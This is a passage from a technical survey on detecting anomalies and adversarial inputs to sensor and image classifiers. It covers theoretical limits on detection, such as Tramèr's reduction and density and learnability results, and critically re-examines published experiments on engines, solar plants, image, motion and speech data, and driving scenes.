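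false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV.

A detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of normal and adversarial inputs. If TV is 0.3 and engineers tolerate a 1% false-alarm rate, no detector can catch more than 31% of attacks. If TV is 0, no detector can do better than flagging inputs at random.

Computing features from the data cannot raise TV, because any detector that works on features is also a detector that works on the raw data. Adding a sensor may raise TV a lot and never lowers it, because a detector can ignore the extra channel. Suppose a camera and a radar each report a clear road half the time and always agree, and an attacker replaces the camera's report with a coin toss. The distribution of each channel alone is unchanged, so TV is 0 for any per-channel detector. For the pair, TV is 0.5, and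 a cross-sensor check that flags disagreement catches half the attacked frames with no false alarms. To bring TV back to 0, the attacker has to falsify the radar's report to match the camera's. Khazraei and colleagues likewise find that a stealthy attacker may need to compromise other sensors besides the camera.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

The bound above holds for attacks of any size. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proves a more specific theorem for attacks that can move an input only a limited distance. It concerns classifiers that may reject an input instead of labelling it, such as an image classifier with a novelty detector attached. Tramèr calls this combined system a detector. A detector is robust at distance ε on a clean input x if it labels x correctly and, at every point within ε of x, either rejects or gives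 the correct label.

From any such detector one can build an ordinary classifier that never rejects and is at least as accurate against attacks of up to ε/2. For a received input x̂, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that point's label.

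Suppose the detector is robust on x and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. Then x lies inside the search region and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds an accepted point. It may find a different accepted point x′ first, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. Any point the detector accepts within ε of x has the correct label. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

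The search makes the classifier impractical. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can move up or down by as many as 4 brightness levels, there are up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, candidates to search. Faster search methods may miss the accepted points, because a neural network's accepted region can have almost any shape. But the construction needs no extra training data, which Tramèr considers important because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

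Engineers can therefore compare a claim about a detector with the best known classifier at half the distance. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Miller and colleagues claimed that their 2019 detector was at least 75% accurate at a distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, but the best known one reached only 30%. For the Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues, the implied accuracy was 81% and the best known was 59%. Tramèr suspects that the claims were wrong, rather than that the detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks and informed attackers later broke several of the detectors.

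Mathematically certified results fit the theorem better. One classifier has a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value can change by up to 4 brightness levels, and one detector has a certified accuracy of 37% when each can change by up to 8.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. However, it then also rejects clean inputs near the border between two labels. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a fast detector with a similar trade-off, based on a limit on how quickly a network's outputs can change as the input changes. Under this limit, an attack within ε can give a wrong label only a narrow lead over the right one, so the detector rejects inputs whose top label leads narrowly.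 When a network's limit is known exactly, the detector provably rejects every successful attack within ε. False alarms rise with ε because the detector has to reject inputs with wider leads.

These results apply most directly to altered pixels. They are harder to apply to stickers and patches, because Tramèr's proof adds two distances. If the attacker changes one patch and the search changes a second patch elsewhere, x′ differs from x by two patches, and the guarantee of a detector that is robust to single patches doesn't cover x′. The results are even harder to apply to spoofed signals, because a false satellite position can be kilometres off and a phantom car can add a cluster of LiDAR points. An ε large enough to cover such changes would also cover genuine inputs with other labels, so no detector could meet the definition. One of the 14 detectors had this problem even with images of handwritten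 digits, since its claimed ε exceeded the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust or distrust a high detection rate for spoofing.

If the attacker can alter the camera but not the LiDAR, the theorem still holds for the two channels together, but the classifier it produces also uses the unaltered LiDAR data. A robust classifier of this kind is much less surprising than a robust camera-only one, because LiDAR alone may be enough to recognise a car. The 30% record for image classifiers is therefore no longer the right benchmark, though it would still be a fair one for reading traffic lights, where LiDAR doesn't help.

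### Density depends on the representation

Gaussian, mixture and flow detectors all treat inputs with low probability density as abnormal. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this can fail even when the detector knows the density exactly. If an invertible function f rewrites x in other numbers, the density at f(x) becomes

p(x) / |det J(x)|,

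where the determinant measures stretching, as in a normalizing flow. The density falls where f spreads points out and rises where f squeezes them together.

For example, suppose a sensor reading x has a standard normal distribution with density p(x). The density at 0 is about 3,000 times the density at 4, so a reading of 4 looks very abnormal. Replacing each reading with Φ(x), the share of readings below x, turns 0 into 0.5 and 4 into 0.99997. The slope of Φ at x is p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The replacement loses no information, because x can be recovered from Φ(x), but a perfect density model now rates the two readings as equally normal.

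Ordinary engineering choices can have a similar effect. If LiDAR distances are spread evenly between 1 and 100 metres, every distance has the same density. If the software stores their logarithms, the density at 1 metre is a hundredth of the density at 100 metres, and nearby objects look abnormal. Switching from metres to feet doesn't cause this problem because it divides every density by the same number. Le Lan and Dinh mention camera tuning, high-dynamic-range processing and downsampling as steps that transform image data without anyone considering their effect on anomaly detection.

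They also build an image in which almost all pixels are nearly black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a dark grey barely lighter than the black. (The paper gives a far smaller share for white, but the black and white densities match only at 1 in 1,001.) A viewer would pick out the white pixels, but a detector using the exact density flags only the dark grey ones. The white pixels all have almost the same value, which makes their density as high as that of the black pixels.

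The paper's two main results are more general. The first is that changing a single coordinate can give the data almost any ranking of densities. The second is that one can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point without changing the overall distribution. So mapping the data to a standard Gaussian, as a normalizing flow does, doesn't determine which points are abnormal.

Density can also mislead in the original representation. In the earlier example with 1,000 Gaussian features, the mean got the most normal score. The density at the mean of a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a typical sample, yet typical samples lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 away from the mean, because the volume available at a given distance grows so quickly with distance. A typicality test flags unusually high log densities as well as unusually low ones, so it catches an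 input at the mean. But it can't distinguish between inputs once a function like Φ has made all the densities equal.

Le Lan and Dinh consider it more promising to divide the density of normal data by the density of a background distribution. Changing the representation divides both densities by the same Jacobian determinant, so their ratio stays the same. However, engineers then have to guess how anomalies are distributed, whereas scoring by density alone assumes a uniform background.

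These results mean that more data and a better density model cannot make up for a bad representation. They don't prove that density-based detectors fail on real sensors, and the functions in the proofs are contrived. The feature experiments are better evidence of the practical effect.

### Learning to detect unknown anomalies

Even with a good representation, normal data may not contain enough information to find the right boundary. Fang, Li and colleagues study this problem in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They consider sets of possible situations, each pairing a normal distribution with an abnormal one. Detection is learnable for a set if a single algorithm, given only normal samples, gets arbitrarily close to the performance of the best available detector in every situation in the set as the number of samples grows.

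If the set includes every possible pair of normal data and anomalies, detection is not learnable, whether measured by error rate or AUROC, because the same normal data can be paired with different anomalies that require different detectors. For instance, where normal and abnormal inputs overlap, the better decision depends on how common anomalies are there, which cannot be determined from normal data.

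Fang and colleagues show that even when overlap is ruled out, detection can remain unlearnable if the available detectors have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that they can sort into two groups in every possible way. Practical neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension. The proof requires infinitely many possible inputs, while digitised sensors can produce only finitely many. But for a one-class detector with finitely many inputs, the paper shows that detection is learnable only if the available detectors include almost every possible rule for accepting and flagging them, which requires more flexibility than any practical detector has.

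Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that even unlimited flexibility in the detector would not help. In one of their examples, all anomalies have the same value between 0 and 1, and a perfect detector accepts every other number in that range. No number of normal samples is enough to identify that value. They also prove that if a fraction *a* of inputs is abnormal, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below *a*(1 − *a*) in every case where normal and abnormal inputs do not overlap. With 1% anomalies, that limit is 0.99%, compared with an error of 1% for a detector that never flags anything.

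Detection becomes learnable if the anomalies are always more than a known distance τ from the normal data. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 can then accept every input within τ of a training point and flag the rest. It never accepts an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as training points fill in the normal region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a similar result for data without a fixed gap, if either the normal or the abnormal density cannot change too abruptly. Both results also need a known limit on how widely the normal data spread if the sample size is to be fixed in advance.

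The required sample size can still be enormous. If the normal data fill a cube whose sides are 10τ long, it contains 100 cells of side τ with two features and 10²⁰ with twenty. Real sensor data usually occupy a much smaller part of the feature space, which may be why nearest-neighbour detectors work at all.

A known gap is a plausible assumption for a dead camera or a wildly wrong temperature reading, but less plausible for fog, which can be arbitrarily thin. An attacker who knows τ can change the features by less than τ. So these positive results support using novelty detectors to catch gross faults and large shifts, but not to catch an attacker who makes small changes.

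### Guarantees for classifiers that may abstain

The learnability results apply to detectors that must recognise every anomaly. A less demanding goal is to avoid wrong labels, either by labelling an unusual input correctly or by declining to label it. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove such a guarantee against an attacker who knows the classifier and the algorithm, has unlimited computing power, and can replace test inputs with anything.

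The guarantee requires that the correct label be a fixed function of the input, that this function belong to a known family of VC dimension d, and that the algorithm receive a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to reject. The batch is necessary because an attacker who finds one input that the classifier mislabels can submit it thousands of times, and an algorithm that judges inputs one by one cannot detect the repetition.

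The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. It then looks for another classifier in the family that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats this until no such classifier remains. The correct labelling function is in the family and agrees with h on the training data. If h still made many errors on the accepted test inputs, the correct function would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would not have stopped. False rejections stay rare because the algorithm never rejects a training input, and unmodified test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

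With n training and n test inputs, the share of test inputs that the algorithm accepts and mislabels and the share of normal inputs that it rejects are both at most

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 6%. For d = 1,000 it is 59%, and for a neural network with millions of parameters it would probably exceed 100%, which guarantees nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than a constant times √(d/n) for every family. Bounded perturbations are easier. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) proves that a number of examples proportional to d divided by the tolerated error is enough, so halving the error takes twice as many examples instead of roughly four times.

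The guarantee limits rejections only on normal data. The algorithm may reject every image from a new town, as a novelty detector might. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) assigns a fixed loss to each rejection. If an attacker corrupts 5% of the test inputs and the loss for a rejection is a fifth of the loss for an error, the total loss is at most 1% plus a term that shrinks roughly as d/n.

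A moving car cannot collect 100,000 frames before each braking decision, so the batch condition suits daily checks of recorded data better than live control. Spoofing can also break the condition on labels. If a laser produces exactly the LiDAR points that a real car would, the same data can come from a car or an empty road, and no function of the LiDAR data alone gives the right answer in both cases. Adding a radar channel that the attacker has not touched can restore the condition.

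Goldwasser and colleagues gave the attacker unlimited computing power, which no real attacker has. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) limits both sides' computing power and still allows arbitrary inputs. It proves that every classification task learnable within a certain budget has either an attack that fools every defender whose computing budget is well below the square root of the attacker's, or a defence that holds against every attacker whose budget is well below the square root of the defender's, or both. A defence holds if the model labels the attacker's inputs mostly correctly or flags them at a different rate from normal ones. Tramèr's reduction does not apply because the inputs need not be close to clean ones, computing power is limited, and detection is judged by the flag rate over many inputs.

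The theorem does not show which of the two exists for a particular camera or radar task, and the defence it guarantees can be very weak. In one setting Gluch and colleagues work out, the model may mislabel up to 54% of the attacker's inputs. If it mislabels more, the guaranteed difference in flag rates is only 0.1 percentage points. Confirming a difference that small can take about a million inputs, or 14 hours of video at 20 frames a second.

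## Laboratory tests on digitally attacked inputs

The theorems bound how well a detector can perform against the best possible attack. Most experiments use weaker attacks, designed to fool a prediction model but not the detector. Researchers fit the detector to clean data, use the prediction model's gradients to alter some of the test inputs, and count how many of the altered inputs the detector flags.

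These tests can show whether an attack leaves a trace in the features. Because the attacker makes no effort to remove that trace, failing the test is stronger evidence against a detector than passing is in its favor. A detector that misses these attacks is unlikely to catch an attacker who knows about it. The clean test inputs also tend to come from the same recording or simulation as the training data, so the false-alarm rate may not hold in a new town or with a worn sensor.

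### Simulated aircraft engines

*DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) used C-MAPSS, a set of aircraft-engine simulations from NASA. Each engine produces 21 sensor measurements, such as temperatures and pressures, which a neural network uses to predict when the engine will fail. The data come in four sets. The simplest, FD001, has one operating condition and one kind of fault, and the most complex, FD004, has six operating conditions and two kinds of fault.

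The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes an altered input in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

L is the prediction model's error and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The formula shifts each value by ε in whichever direction increases the error. Gungor and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and randomly placed attacked samples in the test data at rates of 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. Because the formula shifts every value with a nonzero gradient, it represents an attacker who controls all the sensors rather than a single channel.

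The detector worked on 37 features:

- eight statistics of a sliding window of readings: minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation, range and two ratios
- four measures from chaos theory, including sample entropy, which rises with the irregularity of a signal, and the Hurst exponent, which measures its long-term memory
- 25 numbers from the inner layer of an autoencoder that had learned to remove added noise.

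Gungor and colleagues describe the eight statistics as computed for each measurement separately. For 21 sensors that would give 168 numbers, but the total of 37 features leaves room for only eight. The statistics therefore seem to be pooled over the sensors, although the paper doesn't explain how. The autoencoder takes 20 inputs at once, so its 25 features also mix sensors. An alarm applies to the engine's data as a whole and can't identify a particular sensor. DODEM therefore tests one detector on merged data and doesn't provide evidence about per-channel detectors.

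The local outlier factor reached an average F2 score of 89% over the four data sets and the four shares of attacked samples, compared with 63% for the one-class support vector machine. The local outlier factor scored up to 100% on FD001 but only 80% on FD004, which Gungor and colleagues attributed to complexity. That is plausible, since attacks are harder to distinguish from normal data that vary more.

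The system also switches to a prediction model retrained on attacked data when it flags a sample, and uses the ordinary model for the rest. By the paper's measure, this made predictions up to 64.6% more robust than the ordinary model alone.

### How much of the F2 score is the detector?

Both detectors have a setting that fixes the share of training samples left outside the normal region. It is called ν in the support vector machine and "contamination" in the local outlier factor. Gungor and colleagues tried six values of each, from 0.001 to 0.2, and reported the best F2 score. For the local outlier factor, contamination changes only the threshold, so the 89% is the average score at thresholds chosen using the correct labels. An engineer with only clean data would probably get a lower score.

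F2 also depends on how many of the test samples are attacks. On FD003, the local outlier factor scored 78% when 1% of the samples were attacked and 98% when 20% were. Gungor and colleagues conclude that attacks are harder to recognise when they are scarce. But a detector that doesn't change at all can produce almost the same rise. Suppose it always catches 98% of attacks and flags 1% of normal samples, and the test set has 10,000 samples:

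| Share attacked | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | F2 | F2 of a detector that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 50% | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 1,960 of 2,000 | 80 of 8,000 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The extra attacks raise precision, which raises F2. The local outlier factor compares each test sample with the training data, so in principle the other test samples don't affect its score. However, when attacks are common, a sliding window may contain more attacked readings and therefore look more anomalous. Some of the rise in F2 could therefore reflect better detection, but judging by the table, most of it seems to come from the higher precision.

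Attacks are likely to make up far less than 1% of the data in service. With one attacked sample in 1,000, the detector in the table would have an F2 score of 0.33. Reporting a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each data set would have avoided this problem, since neither depends on the share of attacks.

### A solar plant with one series of readings

*Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Examples in Regression Tasks* (Santana, Silva and colleagues, 2021), which DODEM cites, used real measurements of the power output of a 1,020-panel solar plant in Londrina, Brazil, recorded every 15 minutes. Neural networks forecast the output from recent readings. The detectors were again the local outlier factor and the one-class support vector machine, fitted to 11 features of each window of legitimate readings. This is a true single-channel test, because the only input is one series of power readings.

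The attacker had some of the training data but not the forecasting network, so they trained a logistic regression as a substitute, used FGSM on old data to find a perturbation, and added it to the current readings. Santana and colleagues tried 40 perturbation sizes, from ε = 0.05 to ε = 2, and three timing patterns: random moments, every second instance, and alternating groups of attacked and clean instances.

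At ε = 0.15, this fairly crude attack raised one network's forecast error by 711%. The defence replaced each flagged window with the last one the detector had accepted, which cut the increase to 20%.

The average F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was close to 90%. The best settings, again picked by comparing results on attacked data, gave 95.86% for the local outlier factor and 93.12% for the support vector machine. The average overstates how well the detectors handle small attacks, because larger attacks were easier to detect (a correlation of 0.65 between size and detection performance) and 38 of the 40 sizes were larger than the 0.1 used in DODEM. The timing pattern hardly mattered, with a correlation of 0.02.

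A detector can also have a high F1 here despite a high false-alarm rate. The lowest ν that Santana and colleagues tried was 0.1, which allows up to a tenth of the legitimate training windows to fall outside the boundary. In two of the three timing patterns, about half the instances are attacks, so a detector that catches all of them and flags 10% of normal windows has an F1 of 0.95. At a plant that checks one window for every reading, the same detector would raise nine or ten false alarms on a day without attacks.

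The two studies rank the detectors in opposite orders. Santana and colleagues found the support vector machine significantly better overall, while in DODEM the local outlier factor performed best on every data set. The size of the attacks may explain part of this difference, since at the solar plant the local outlier factor did better against small ones. The thresholds may also contribute, because Santana and colleagues set the local outlier factor to leave out at most one in 2,000 training windows, compared with up to one in ten for the support vector machine. A comparison at equal false-alarm rates, or by AUROC, would better show which score is better. Neither study is a good reason to prefer one detector.

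More recent work on solar plants tests attacks that don't follow a gradient. *Photo-Set* (2025) fits the same two detectors and an isolation forest, which isolates unusual points by random splits, to 107,260 normal samples from a simulated plant with 22 measured quantities. Its 12 test scenarios include falsified measurements, falsified commands and altered inverter software. In one of them, the attacker lowers the inverter's power setting from about 37 kW to 0.1 kW while the sunlight stays the same. An output of 0.1 kW is normal at dawn, so a detector that uses only the power series, as in Londrina, could miss the attack if the drop looked like nightfall. In the benchmark, some attacks were much easier to detect than others.

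### Early image detectors

Most of the evidence on digital attacks comes from image classifiers. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, built a detector that needs only the classifier and its clean training images. It represents each image by features from an inner layer of OverFeat, an image classifier from 2013, and finds the 1,000 training images with the most similar features. The score is the share of these neighbours, weighted by closeness, that have the label the classifier assigned to the input. If an attack makes the classifier label a jack-o'-lantern a "cellular telephone", the score is near zero because few or none of the neighbours are telephones.

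The researchers attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with FGSM and L-BFGS, an older method that searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. At the threshold where false alarms and missed attacks are equally common, accuracy was about 70% with raw features. Reducing the 1,024 features to 256 and rescaling them to equal variance raised it to 85%. A looser threshold accepted more than 98% of the clean images but caught only about half of the attacks.

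The score depends on a mismatch between an image's features and its label. Attacks that gave an image a similar label, such as "pop bottle" for a wine bottle, were among the hardest to detect. The method detected the classifier's ordinary mistakes less accurately than attacks, at 63.6%. It also has no obvious equivalent for models that predict a number, such as the remaining life of an engine.

Lee and colleagues reported much higher figures a year later with their Mahalanobis score. They used three sets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. Besides FGSM, they tested three attacks that take longer to compute:

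- The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps.
- DeepFool approximates the classifier's decision boundary by flat surfaces and looks for the shortest way across.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) uses gradient descent to find a change that is both small and effective.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet classifier, the AUROC was 99.9% for FGSM, 99.6% for BIM, 95.8% for CW and 91.6% for DeepFool. The paper's introduction describes 95.8% as the share of CW images detected when 95% of normal images pass, but the results table lists it as an AUROC, which is a weaker claim.

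These figures come from the version of the method trained on labelled examples of the attack it will face. When Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on FGSM alone, its AUROC against DeepFool fell from 91.6% to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.7% to 72.2% on SVHN. Its AUROC against BIM, a close relative of FGSM, was still 98.9% on CIFAR-10. Neither set of results shows how well a detector fitted only to clean images would perform.

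### When a combined detector does worse

In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) noticed that different detectors catch different adversarial images, and combined three scores in a system called ENAD. The scores are the Mahalanobis distance, the score of a one-class support vector machine, and local intrinsic dimensionality, which uses distances to the nearest neighbours to estimate in how many directions the data spread around a point. ENAD computes all three at several layers of the classifier and weights them with a logistic regression trained on labelled attacks.

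The tests covered the same three image sets, two classifiers and four attacks as those of Lee and colleagues, which makes 24 combinations. With training examples from the right attack, ENAD had the best AUROC in 22 of them, counting one tie. Tuned on FGSM and tested on the other three attacks, it came first in only 7 of 18, while the support vector machine alone came first in 9. The results on CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet classifier show what can go wrong. In each cell, the first AUROC is for a detector tuned on the attack in question and the second for one tuned on FGSM:

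| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.1% → 98.1% | 78.5% → 76.8% | 86.9% → 82.1% |
| One-class support vector machine | 99.3% → 95.8% | 79.3% → 77.5% | 89.0% → 84.6% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 98.1% → 31.5% | 70.1% → 70.3% | 72.8% → 72.6% |
| ENAD (all three) | 99.5% → 60.3% | 83.1% → 79.2% | 92.2% → 84.7% |

With an AUROC of 31.5%, local intrinsic dimensionality did worse than guessing, rating most BIM images as more normal than clean ones. The logistic regression had learned its weights for the detectors' scores from FGSM images, and these weights were wrong for BIM. Two of the three detectors would have caught the attack on their own. Craighero and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights for an unknown attack may be impossible, and suggest averaging or voting instead.

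They added random noise to some clean images and counted these as benign, so a detector couldn't succeed merely by flagging noise. This control is worth copying. DODEM and the solar-plant study lacked it, so their detectors may have responded to any disturbance of the right size, including the kind a loose cable would cause.

### Small changes in newer tests

DeepFool and CW remain hard to detect in newer work. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared feature space. The paper's simplest detector measures how close an image is to the place in that space that attacks tend to move images towards. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, its AUROC was 93.9% for FGSM and 87.8% for AutoAttack, a widely used suite of strong attacks. It was only 66.8%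 for DeepFool and 66.3% for CW.

Much of this difference may come from the size of the change rather than the sophistication of the attack. FGSM and AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, while DeepFool and CW look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. An attacker who only wants a wrong label has no reason to use the full 8 levels.

Krakover and colleagues' full detector compares an image with ten phrases, such as "An image with noise", and calibrates the result on 200 clean images. For three of the four classifiers tested, it ranked first or second on every attack. It is not trained on attacked images, but its design used some knowledge of attacks. The researchers show an example of a phrase they left out, which is similar in meaning to the chosen ones but separates clean and attacked images poorly.

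The simplest attack can also be the hardest to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) applies a nearest-neighbour detector to a CIFAR-10 classifier, using settings carried over from experiments on backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model during training. The AUROC was 98.2% for projected gradient descent (PGD), another repeated form of FGSM, and 97.2% for AutoAttack, but only 88.0% for FGSM itself. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, had reported almost perfect detection of FGSM. A detector's score on FGSM, the only attack used in DODEM's detection test, is therefore not a reliable lower or upper bound on its scores for other attacks.

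For comparison, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on adversarial images. Across several data sets and models, its AUROC for AutoAttack ranged from 91.0% to 99.9% and exceeded 96% in 15 of 18 cases. When trained on PGD alone, the detector also worked fairly well on other attacks. The 97.2% above falls within this range, but the two studies used different images and models, so this is only a rough sign that training only on normal inputs need not weaken detection much against strong attacks that use their whole budget.

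### Motion sensors and speech

Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025), the team that developed DODEM, returned to time series in *ReLATE+*. They fitted detectors to the Fourier and wavelet transforms of clean recordings. The Fourier transform describes a signal by its frequencies over the whole recording, and the wavelet transform by its frequencies at particular moments. They tested the detectors on six public gesture and motion datasets against seven attacks, with ε = 0.1 for attacks that have this setting.

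The system classifies a whole data set at a time. It calculates the share of samples flagged with each transform and uses the higher share. It labels the data clean if that share is below 13%, fully attacked if it is above 87%, and partly attacked in between. Kocal and colleagues chose these limits by comparing errors on validation data. The system correctly labeled 40 of 42 combinations of data set and attack as fully attacked.

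That count is less impressive than it looks. On BasicMotions, which has only 40 training recordings, the Fourier detector flagged every clean sample, so the system also called the clean data fully attacked. Its seven correct answers there carry no information, which leaves 33 out of 35. (The wavelet detector alone would have handled this data set well, with no false alarms and at least 97.5% of attacks caught.)

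Both failures involved DeepFool. On Cricket, a set of umpires' hand signals, the better transform flagged 54.2% of the attacked samples. On NATOPS, a set of aircraft-handling gestures, it flagged 15.6% of the attacked samples, hardly more than the 12.2% of clean samples it flagged. Kocal and colleagues explain that DeepFool's minimal changes often leave little distortion in either transform. Excluding BasicMotions, the false-alarm rate on the other five data sets was between 3.7% and 12.2%, so even the successful cases would produce frequent false alarms if the system judged one sample at a time.

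The largest of these tests, reported in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, covers 628,000 adversarial speech recordings (800 hours) made with four attack methods against eight systems that verify a speaker's identity. Some recordings went to the system as files, and others passed through a loudspeaker and a microphone first. The detector trained only on genuine speech and had an equal error rate of 11.2%. This means that when its threshold is set so that both error rates are equal, it flags about one in nine genuine recordings and misses the same share of attacks. A traditional one-class classifier had an equal error rate of about 37%, which is 26.2 percentage points higher. The newer detector differs mainly in its training, which is meant to preserve more of the information in a pre-trained audio model's features.

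## Experiments that change the feature representation

The speech test suggests that detection depends on the features as well as the score. An attack can escape detection either by barely changing the features or by changing them a lot in a way that still makes them resemble the features of normal inputs.

### Attacks that land among normal data

Melis, Demontis and colleagues measured both effects on the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid research robot, in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017). The robot crops the object in view to 128 × 128 pixels, and a network pre-trained on ImageNet photographs turns the crop into 4,096 features. A small classifier on top of the network learns object names from a human teacher. The robot retrains only this classifier because it lacks the computing power to retrain the network.

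The researchers first shifted each training image in a random direction by a Euclidean distance of 10, which is about 0.05 brightness levels per pixel value. This moved the feature vector by 0.022 on average. A shift of the same length in the direction an attacker would choose moved it by 2.386, more than 100 times as far. A detector that uses these features would barely respond to faint random noise but could detect an equally faint attack.

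However, this sensitivity also lets an attacker manipulate the features. The attack in the study searches within a fixed distance of the original image for the version that the classifier most confidently mislabels. As a defence, Melis and colleagues used a support vector machine whose score for each object falls with distance from that object's training data, and rejected any image for which no object had a positive score. Like a novelty detector, this classifier rejects inputs that are far from its training data, though it is not a pure novelty detector because it trains on labelled objects.

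The defence worked well against small attacks, which moved features out of their own class but not into another. The researchers call these blind-spot examples. Larger attacks moved the features into the region of a different class, where the rejection rule accepted them. Larger attacks were easier to detect at the solar plant, where the attacker only made the forecast less accurate. In this experiment, the attacker used the larger change to imitate a particular class, which raised the same score that the rejection rule checked. A stricter threshold helped but also rejected more genuine images.

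Once the features of an attacked cup match those of a real plate, no scoring rule based on those features can separate the two. Melis and colleagues conclude that engineers then have to change the features, for example by training the network so that small changes in the image cause only small changes in the features. That would make it harder for an attacker to steer the features, but it would also weaken the changes in the features that reveal small attacks.

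### Foundation models on driving scenes

A foundation model is a network trained on a large and varied data set for use in many tasks. Keser and colleagues tested whether such models give better features for monitoring a car's camera. They took image features from four of them:

- CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions.
- DINO learned from ImageNet photographs without labels.
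- DINOv2 used a related method on a much larger collection.
- Grounding DINO learned to find objects described in text. Its image network is a Swin Transformer, which analyses small patches and then merges them into larger regions.

The researchers left the networks unchanged and fitted five scoring methods to features of Cityscapes street images. Lost and Found, one of the two sets of abnormal images, shows real obstacles such as lost cargo on German roads. For the other set, a generative model painted unusual objects into Cityscapes images. The table gives FPR95 (lower is better), first for Lost and Found, then for the painted objects.

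| Features | Average similarity | Similarity to mean | One-class SVM | Gaussian mixture | Normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 47%, 83% | 52%, 82% | 54%, 85% | 32%, 58% | 16%, 2% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50x64 | 24%, 54% | 27%, 54% | 24%, 54% | 23%, 53% | 37%, 43% |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | 43%, 77% | 37%, 77% | 68%, 80% | 52%, 74% | 54%, 63% |

Grounding DINO's features contained the information needed to detect the painted objects, but only the flow made full use of it. With CLIP features, simple scores worked almost as well as complex ones. The one-class support vector machine may have done badly partly because Keser and colleagues chose the kernel that gave the training images the highest average score, a criterion that does not favor a tight boundary.

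Neither test isolates unfamiliar objects perfectly. The Lost and Found images come from separate drives, so a detector may react to something other than the obstacle. The painted images share their backgrounds with Cityscapes, but the generative model may leave traces that a sensitive detector could respond to. The 2% result is therefore weaker evidence about real obstacles than the 16% result.

The first two scores in the table are nearly the same calculation. Keser and colleagues consider average similarity too slow for a moving car, because it uses every training image. But the average cosine equals

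(f/‖f‖) · (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ/‖fᵢ‖,

so engineers can compute the sum once in advance and need only one multiplication of two vectors per image. Similarity to the mean differs only in averaging the training vectors before scaling them to length 1, which gives long vectors more weight. On the painted objects, the two scores have almost identical results. On Lost and Found, AUROC for Grounding DINO is 88% with average similarity and 82% with similarity to the mean, but another table in the same paper gives 88% for both. The apparent advantage of average similarity may be an error.

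### Does the training data explain the gain?

Keser and colleagues also compared foundation models with networks of the same architecture trained only on ImageNet. The figures are again FPR95.

| Network and score | Training | Lost and Found | Painted objects | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, flow | ImageNet | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| Swin-B, flow | Grounding DINO | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
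| ResNet-50, mixture | ImageNet | 62% | 75% | 28% | 23% |
| ResNet-50, mixture | CLIP | 36% | 66% | 47% | 43% |

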